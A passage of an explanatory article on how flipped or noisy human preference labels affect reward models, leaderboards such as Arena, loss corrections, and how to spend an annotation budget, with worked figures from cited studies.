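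The judge in this test was a reward model trained on the Anthropic labels, so the results measure how far the picks drifted from that model's preferences, not from people's. Wu also did not run full reinforcement learning, which pushes a system towards high scores over many rounds and could do more damage.

### Why held-out accuracy hides the damage

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons that the same annotators labelled in the same way. Measured accuracy is the rate at which the model agrees with these imperfect labels. If the model's errors are independent of the label errors, this rate is the probability that both are right plus the probability that both are wrong, as it is for agreement between two annotators. When 75% of test labels are right, a reward model that is right 90% of the time has a measured accuracy of 70%, and one that is right 80% of the time has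 65%. A 10-point decline in true accuracy therefore appears as a 5-point decline, which is easy to mistake for chance variation.

Systematic error is worse than random error because a reward model that learns it scores higher on test labels containing the same error. If annotators wrongly pick the longer answer in 20% of pairs and are right in the rest, a reward model that copies them scores 100%, while one that always identifies the better answer scores 80%.

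Accuracy also ignores the size of the score gaps, which matters in reinforcement learning. In theory, training with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point ends with

odds of writing A over B = starting odds × e^(score gap / penalty strength)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. With even starting odds and a penalty strength of 1, a gap of 2.20 leads the system to write A 90% of the time. A gap of 1.05 leads to 74%. If flips shrank every gap by the same proportion, a developer could compensate with a weaker penalty, but they shrink wide gaps more.

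In the experiments in *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), accuracy was a poor guide to answer quality. The paper used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, and simulated labelling errors that depended on features of the answers. On a variant of the Anthropic data, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy only from 98.9% to 93.5%, but the share of prompts on which an LLM judge preferred the trained system's answer to the starting system's fell from 87% to 34%. On another dataset, flipping 40% of the labels lowered accuracy to 51.9%, close to chance, but the judge still preferred the trained system's answer 64% of the time.

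Score gaps can be inaccurate even without added errors. In *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. A popular reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had a single correct answer, but at only 0.57 when several answers could be right. The size of the difference is uncertain because the estimates are three people's guesses and only 44 prompts had a single correct answer.

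A statistical test can detect damage to a reward model that accuracy misses. Wu compared a corrupted reward model with an uncorrupted one on the same pairs. The test detected the corruption in 64% of cases when 10% of the labels were swapped, and in every case when 20% were. However, developers rarely have an uncorrupted model for comparison.

### Leaderboards built on the same model

Public leaderboards such as Arena also use the Bradley-Terry model, but they give each AI system one score instead of scoring individual answers. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) took about 55,000 Arena votes on 64 systems and replaced 10% of them with random votes to simulate visitors who didn't care how they voted. Of the three systems they followed, one rose from 39th to 34th place, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st. Zhao,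 Rush and Goyal warn that such votes are hard to detect because a random vote looks the same as one from someone with unusual taste.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which system ranked first. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two systems, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates the scores exactly. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes swapped the top two systems, both versions of GPT-4.

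In both removed votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker system. The paper is inconsistent about which version started in first place. In MIT's *Study* (2026), a news article about the research, senior author Tamara Broderick says the voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention, or not known which answer was better.

| Ranking | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Total |
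|---|---|---|
| Arena | 2 | 57,477 |
| Arena for websites (WebDev) | 18 | 10,501 |
| Arena for images (Vision) | 28 | 29,845 |
| Arena for web search (Search) | 61 | 24,469 |
| MT-bench, judged by people | 92 | 3,355 |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 |

Huang and colleagues think MT-bench may be more stable because it uses expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions. It also compares only six systems, so its top-ranked system may face less competition.

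These are worst cases. When the researchers removed 1% of Arena votes (about 575) at random, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials. Much of the sensitivity comes from the narrow gap between the leader and the runner-up. After the researchers removed all the runner-up's comparisons, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of two.

The leaderboard results can't show how many bad labels it takes to spoil a reward model, because ranking near-equals is a harder test than training one. A leaderboard has to put even two almost identical systems in order, so a tiny change in either score can swap them. A reward model that misorders two almost identical answers does little harm, because either would serve the user about equally well. Training has its own difficulty, though, because reinforcement learning steers the AI system towards whatever answers the reward model overrates.

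### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If flips are random and their rate is known, developers can undo the average effect. Rearranging the flip formula gives

p = (recorded share − e) / (1 − 2e)

so a recorded 74% and a flip rate of 20% imply a true preference of 90%. Most comparisons have only one label, however, so there is no recorded share to correct. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the same idea to the loss for each label:

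corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the recorded label − e × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose the intended choice is A and the model currently scores A 2 points higher than B. The ordinary loss is 0.13 for a label of A and 2.13 for a label of B. At a 20% flip rate, the corrected loss is −0.54 if the recorded label is A and 2.79 if it is B. The recorded label is A 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, exactly the ordinary loss for an error-free label.

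The corrected losses vary more from label to label, so learning is less precise. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the upper limit on the error grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that at a flip rate of 50% the denominator is zero and the model can learn nothing. Chowdhury and colleagues designed the correction for direct preference optimisation but show that it also works for reward models.

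The method assumes that every pair has the same flip rate and that developers know it. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose the rate by testing several values on held-out data. A small error in the rate can change the results a lot. If the recorded share is 74% and a developer assumes a flip rate of 25% instead of 20%, the inferred preference rises from 90% to 98% and the score gap from 2.20 to 3.89.

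We can't determine the flip rate from the recorded choices either, because a flipped label looks the same as a sincere disagreement. If 26% of people really do prefer the other answer, correcting for flips removes part of a real disagreement.

Some loss functions can handle flipped labels without a known flip rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses losses whose values for a label and its opposite always add up to the same constant. Flips then shrink the differences in average loss without moving its minimum, but only if every pair's label is equally likely to be flipped.

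### When the flip rate depends on the pair

Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across pairs. An annotator is more likely to miss an error near the end of a long answer than one in a short greeting. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel held-out Anthropic pairs. Its labels matched 95.6% of the originals among the 500 pairs where reward models predicted the strongest preference for the chosen answer, but only 16.4% among the 500 where that predicted preference was lowest. GPT-4 and the reward models may share some biases, but a single flip rate would describe this data poorly.

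Xu and colleagues give each pair its own flip rate. When a pair's rate exceeds 50%, most of its labels favor the less preferred response. The average rate can be modest even when some pairs are above 50%. For example, if a quarter of pairs have a flip rate of 60% and the rest have 6.7%, the average is only 20%, but a true 90% preference in the first group appears as 42%.

FA-DPO estimates each pair's flip rate from features such as answer length while it trains the AI system. If the estimate is above 50%, it can train towards the answer labelled as rejected. The researchers flipped labels according to features of the answers and compared three approaches on the UltraFeedback dataset. The figures show accuracy on unflipped test labels.

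| AI system and share of labels flipped | No correction | One flip rate for all pairs | A flip rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| Pythia-1B, 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B, 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 40% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, 40% | 62.1% | 63.1% | 78.5% |

Chowdhury and colleagues' correction, in the middle column, still helped when 10% or 20% of the labels were flipped. When 40% were flipped, Pythia did worse with the correction than without it, and the correction made little difference to the other two systems.

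FA-DPO's advantage is probably smaller on real data. The researchers generated the errors with the same type of statistical model that FA-DPO uses to find them, and flipped the label on every pair above a set threshold, which made the errors unusually predictable. Real annotators' mistakes may not follow such a rule. A method that overrides labels because of an answer's length could also overrule people who sincerely prefer longer answers.

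Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, instead compare each label with those on similar texts and leave out the ones that fit worst. In tests with added label errors, this reduced a reward model's average squared error on one dataset from 0.083 to 0.063, while a correction based on estimated flip rates reduced it only to 0.080.

The same paper uses error-detection software to estimate that 39% of labels in the Anthropic data are wrong, compared with 1 to 6% in three other datasets. The 39% is hard to interpret as a flip rate because Pan and colleagues score answers one at a time; their count of 321,600 items is exactly twice the number of training pairs. A good answer can lose to a better one, so software that scores each answer separately may flag a correct "rejected" label as an error.

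Filtering by consistency also has a limitation, which Pan and colleagues acknowledge. It relies on correct labels fitting the overall pattern better than wrong ones do. If most annotators favor confident answers, their mistakes also form a pattern, and the filter may discard the labels of the few who checked the facts.

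## More labels or better labels

A fixed budget can buy one label on each of many pairs, several labels on each of fewer pairs, or slower and more expert annotation. If mistakes are random and new pairs cost little, labeling many pairs once usually improves a reward model more than labeling a few pairs several times. Slower or more expert annotation is a better use of the money when it raises accuracy enough. It can also reduce systematic errors, which extra labels on the same pair tend to repeat.

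### What 3,000 judgments buy

Suppose a developer can pay for 3,000 judgments from annotators who are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. If three of them judge the same pair and the developer takes the majority choice, then

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

where p is one annotator's accuracy. At 70%, this is 0.343 + 0.441, or 78%. A majority of five is right 84% of the time. But the budget then covers only 1,000 or 600 pairs instead of 3,000.

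Comparing these options requires knowing how much a label of accuracy p is worth. Out of 100 labels at 70% accuracy, the 30 wrong ones cancel 30 of the right ones, which leaves a signal of 2p − 1, or 40%. The random scatter hardly changes, so the number of labels needed grows with 1 / (2p − 1)², as it does when labels are flipped at random. A label is therefore worth roughly (2p − 1)² of an error-free one. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) derives the same factor for the number of labels a classifier needs.

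| Use of the budget | Pairs covered | Accuracy | Value per pair | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment per pair | 3,000 | 70% | 0.16 | 480 |
| Majority of three | 1,000 | 78% | 0.32 | 323 |
| Majority of five | 600 | 84% | 0.45 | 272 |
| One judgment that takes three times as long | 1,000 | 85% | 0.49 | 490 |

A majority of three is worth about twice as much as a single label but costs three times as much. Part of the reason is that the majority label doesn't distinguish a unanimous vote, which is right 93% of the time, from a 2–1 vote, which is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single label. Recording the split raises the value of three votes from 0.32 to 0.37, still less than the 0.48 from labelling three separate pairs.

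If annotators start at 70% accuracy, spending three times as long on each label breaks even when accuracy reaches about 85%, because each label must then be worth three times the original 0.16. This target depends heavily on the starting point. Annotators who start at 60% need to reach only 67%. Those who start at 80% can't break even by tripling their time, because three of their ordinary labels are worth 1.08 in total, while one error-free label is worth 1.

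### When to judge a pair again

The calculation assumes that the developer can always get more pairs, that they cost nothing to prepare, and that each is about equally useful for training the reward model. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) dropped these assumptions and ran tests on 12 standard classification datasets in which they had replaced some correct labels with wrong ones.

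On a dataset of mushrooms with 60% accurate labels, buying more labels for the same 100 examples improved a decision tree more than labelling new examples once, even though the unlabelled examples were free. With 80% accurate labels and 50 starting examples, labelling new examples helped more. The first result goes against the calculation above. Sheng and colleagues explain that repeated labels can help more once further examples bring little improvement. Decision trees also fit individual wrong labels easily, so they may benefit more from clean labels than a large reward model would.

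Preparing a pair can also cost money. By the value rule, three votes at 70% accuracy beat single labels once preparing a pair costs about as much as judging it. Sheng and colleagues tested five labels per example, each 60% accurate, with preparation costing three times as much as a label. Repeated labelling beat single labelling on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. Preparing preference pairs is cheap when users supply the prompts and models write the answers, but it costs far more when specialists write the prompts.

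When annotators differ in skill, the best one may be more accurate than the majority vote. If three annotators are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 79% of the time, slightly less often than the best annotator. If their accuracies are 50%, 70% and 90%, the majority is right only 80% of the time, 10 points below the best annotator. A developer who can identify the best annotator should give that person more of the work, as far as their hours allow.

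Repeated labels improve accuracy more when the developer chooses which items to relabel. Sheng and colleagues started with three labels per example and added two more at a time. When labels were 60% accurate, trained models averaged 73.7% accuracy if the extra labels were spread evenly, and 79.5% if they went to examples where both the existing labels and a trained model were uncertain. Choosing the examples with the most evenly split labels worked badly in the long run, because the method kept selecting the same few and never relabeled those on which the first labels had agreed by chance.

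Two later papers on ordinary classification also favor relabeling selected examples. In *ActiveLab* (2023), this matched or beat labeling each example only once, and seemed vital when more than 20% of labels were wrong. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that asking the same annotator again is statistically equivalent to asking a pool of annotators, but that holds only if the annotator's mistakes are independent each time. An annotator who misunderstands "helpful" will probably misunderstand it again, and one who remembers the pair may repeat the first answer.

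### Estimating accuracy from single labels

A common argument for repeated labels is that developers need them to find out who is reliable. Khetan and colleagues show that a model can do this with one label per item, provided each person labels enough items. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on the raw labels.
2. Estimate each worker's accuracy from how often their labels match the model's predictions.
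3. Retrain the model, with more weight on labels from workers who appear accurate.

They prove that, with this method and a large enough budget, labelling each item once is the best strategy if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. In their experiments, it was still the best strategy when workers were much less accurate. In one simulation, only a fifth of workers knew the answers and the rest chose at random. Another experiment used real crowdworkers' labels of the objects in photographs. With a fixed total of 35,000 labels, labelling each photograph once worked better than labelling fewer photographs up to seven times each.

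The advantage depends on the method. In the first simulation, an older technique that estimates workers' reliability only from how much they agree with one another did better as the number of labels per item rose from one to five. A developer who can't estimate each annotator's accuracy therefore has more reason to collect some repeat labels.

Many preference pairs also have no right answer, unlike photographs. As with filtering by consistency, if most annotators shared a bias, the careful minority would look unreliable.

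### Selecting annotators and accepting batches

Developers have differed on whether to collect more labels or check them more carefully. Bai and colleagues prioritized collecting more. They selected crowdworkers by their writing, which was easier to check than their choices between answers, guessing that good writers would also judge answers well. They hoped that varied data would be about as worthwhile as a smaller dataset with more checking and filtering. The faster workers on Mechanical Turk supplied about 80% of the data.

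In Bai and colleagues' experiments, reward model accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the data doubled. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 comparisons therefore helped about as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so each further gain of the same size required more new labels. They measured accuracy against the same crowd's choices, so the trend can't show whether systematic errors shrank. They also noticed that crowdworkers often preferred answers with links that didn't work, a mistake that more labels from the same crowd would repeat.

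Stiennon and colleagues screened and trained their annotators more strictly but gained little from filtering the finished labels. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence improved the reward model less than confident ones, but leaving them out made it worse. Removing annotators who agreed less with the researchers did not help either.

This is probably because, under the value rule, a label that is right 60% of the time is still worth 0.04, a quarter as much as one that is right 70% of the time. Discarding it saves no money, because the developer has already paid for it. For the next batch, the developer may get more value by paying a more accurate annotator, so it can make sense to hire strictly but filter leniently.

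Some projects check each batch of labels before accepting it. Safe RLHF, which collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, accepted only batches that had at least 90% agreement with its researchers. Such a check needs a reasonably large sample. A batch with 85% true agreement has about a 40% chance of passing a 90% threshold when researchers check 20 labels, and about a 10% chance when they check 100.

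A high agreement threshold also affects which pairs enter the dataset. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers working separately agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Annotators can reach 90% agreement with researchers if the pairs are easier or the instructions specify how to judge more of the close cases. Agreement may also appear to reach 90% if researchers see the annotators' choices first and defer to them.

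Another approach is to tie annotators' pay to their attention. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an annotator who judges some pairs properly and chooses at random on the others. The developer mixes in golden questions, which have known answers, and can base pay on how the annotator does on them. If an annotator is right 90% of the time when attentive but is attentive on only half the pairs, their accuracy is 70%. Full attention would raise each label's value from 0.16 to 0.64, so it would be worth paying up to four times the original fee per label, including any bonus.

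### Tests of selected data

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested whether pairs with high agreement make better training data. They used Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons that had labels from more than one annotator. Agreement ranged from an even split among 22 annotators on one pair to a unanimous vote on another. From these comparisons they built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range, and one selected at random.

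The reward model trained on the balanced range had the highest accuracy on 1,267 random test pairs, and the one trained on the lowest agreement had by far the lowest. The researchers also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the model and the experts put the summaries in the same order.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
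|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that a range of agreement is better than maximum agreement. The balanced set produced the best match on coherence and relevance. It also produced the best summaries when they used the reward model to train a small summarizer, though they scored those summaries by word overlap with a reference summary, which is a crude measure. But the highest-agreement set did much better on factual consistency.

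The random set had the highest average across the four qualities, at 0.63, while the balanced and highest-agreement sets both averaged 0.57. Gooding and Mansoor point out that the random set had nearly the same mix of agreement levels as the balanced one. The experiment is therefore good evidence against training only on evenly split pairs, but weaker evidence that a developer should select pairs by agreement.

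*HelpSteer2-Preference* is a small dataset with several judgments per pair. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators judge most pairs, then used an agreement filter that removed about a third of the pairs. This left 7,118 pairs, so they collected roughly four to seven judgments for each pair they kept. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5% on the RewardBench benchmark. A version that combined a loss using preference strength with ratings of individual answers and a further adjustment scored 94.1%, the highest of more than 140 models in October 2024.

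This shows that a few thousand careful labels can be enough to train a strong reward model on top of a capable language model, but not that the same money would have achieved less with single labels. The small size of Nvidia's dataset seems to have mattered in a later comparison by researchers at Skywork AI, who trained the same kind of reward model on dozens of public datasets and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks. The model scored 63.6 when trained on HelpSteer2 and 68.2 when trained on the larger HelpSteer3, which has about 40,000 pairs. That was almost as high as the score from a collection of about 700,000 pairs (68.7). Combining all the datasets gave 68.9, slightly less than the best single one (69.4).

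### Large-scale curation with people and AI

The same researchers tried to combine volume with careful checking in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million existing preference pairs and kept 26 million. Fewer than 20 trained annotators first verified a small share of the pairs, using search engines and AI tools but making the final decision themselves. LLM judges then labeled more pairs, guided by similar pairs the annotators had verified. The researchers repeated this eight times, each time looking for pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. Finally, they used reward models and LLM judges to check the remaining millions of pairs.

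They tested several versions of the process on an early collection of 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs hardly improved the reward model. The table shows the model's average benchmark score after the eight rounds, before the automatic stage.

| Treatment of the labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered by LLM judges and a reward model, without people | 74.2 |
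| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

How the annotators worked also mattered. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they had written guidance for each pair, and to 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included search and AI tools. Each judgment took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated 10 to 70 cents.

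These results support spending on verification, but they don't show how much crowdsourced labels would benefit from it. More than 99% of the 40 million pairs contain AI-written prompts or answers, and AI systems supplied many of the original labels. Cheap synthetic labels therefore partly explain the failure of the 12 million unchecked pairs. The researchers also say that the benchmark pairs they reviewed have clear winners, which favors a reward model trained on clear cases.

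The paper gives a hypothetical example of how to split a $50,000 budget. Half would buy 50,000 human-verified pairs at 50 cents each. The other half would pay for 500,000 LLM labels at 5 cents each and automatic checks of several million more pairs at 1 cent each, but the LLM labels alone would use up that half, leaving no money for the checks.

*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) tested how to distribute a fixed number of labels when training a search engine. It compared labelling one relevant passage for every query with labelling up to four for a quarter of the queries. The top search results got worse as the number of labels per query rose. The extra labels covered different passages instead of repeating a judgment, so the closest parallel in RLHF is the choice between more prompts and more answers per prompt.

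The existing MultiPref dataset could support a more direct test of expertise. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, each pair has two labels from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers, along with the time each person spent. Researchers could train one reward model on the expert labels and another on as many crowdworker labels as the same money would buy.

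### What agreement filters remove

Filtering by agreement removes mostly hard pairs and still leaves some wrong labels. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with annotators right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with annotators right 60% of the time. A developer who keeps only pairs on which three annotators agree will keep 86% of the easy pairs but only 28% of the hard ones. Easy pairs then make up three quarters of the dataset, and 23% of the remaining hard pairs are still labeled wrong, even though all three annotators agreed.

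The filter also removes minority views. Suppose 75% of people prefer a detailed answer, 25% prefer a brief one, and nobody makes a mistake.

| Rule for keeping labels | Share of labels for the brief answer | Score gap a reward model would learn |
|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 25% | 1.10 |
| Majority of three | 16% | 1.69 |
| Only unanimous votes of three | 4% | 3.30 |

The larger gap would be an improvement if the 25% of labels that favor the brief answer were mistakes. But if they are sincere preferences, the reward model learns that almost nobody wants a brief answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes an ideal label as a random draw from the population's preferences, and by that standard the dissenting labels belong in the data.

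Published datasets lose both kinds of pair. *HelpSteer2-Preference* excludes a pair from training when its labels average out to no winner, as happens when two annotators slightly prefer one answer and a third slightly prefers the other. Skywork AI's annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. The researchers took this approach because reward models in their early experiments tended to rely on surface features such as formatting when the data contained opposite preferences. They describe these experiments as too limited for firm conclusions.

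Which data is better also depends on what the reward model is for. In Skywork AI's comparison of public datasets, a reward model trained on 100,000 Arena votes had one of the lower average scores (61.7). But on the benchmark of real people's preferences it scored higher (69.4) than models trained on any other public dataset, perhaps because that benchmark's voters resemble Arena's.

Developers can keep the individual judgments instead of reducing them to one label. Sheng and colleagues trained on a weighted copy of each example for every label it had received. This worked at least as well as majority voting, and usually better, when label accuracy was 60%, but it had no advantage at 80%. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle sensitive information, has a median of two annotators per prompt, so a majority vote often couldn't settle a disagreement. One of its two reward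 methods gives an LLM judge all the annotators' choices and written reasons to use when scoring new answers.

Gooding and Mansoor suggest labelling obvious pairs automatically and leaving the subtle ones to people. This would save money on the obvious pairs, but people are least accurate on the subtle ones. When the two answers differ on facts, part of the saving should pay for annotators' time to check them. When they differ in taste, it should pay for more annotators, so that the reward model can learn how opinions vary.
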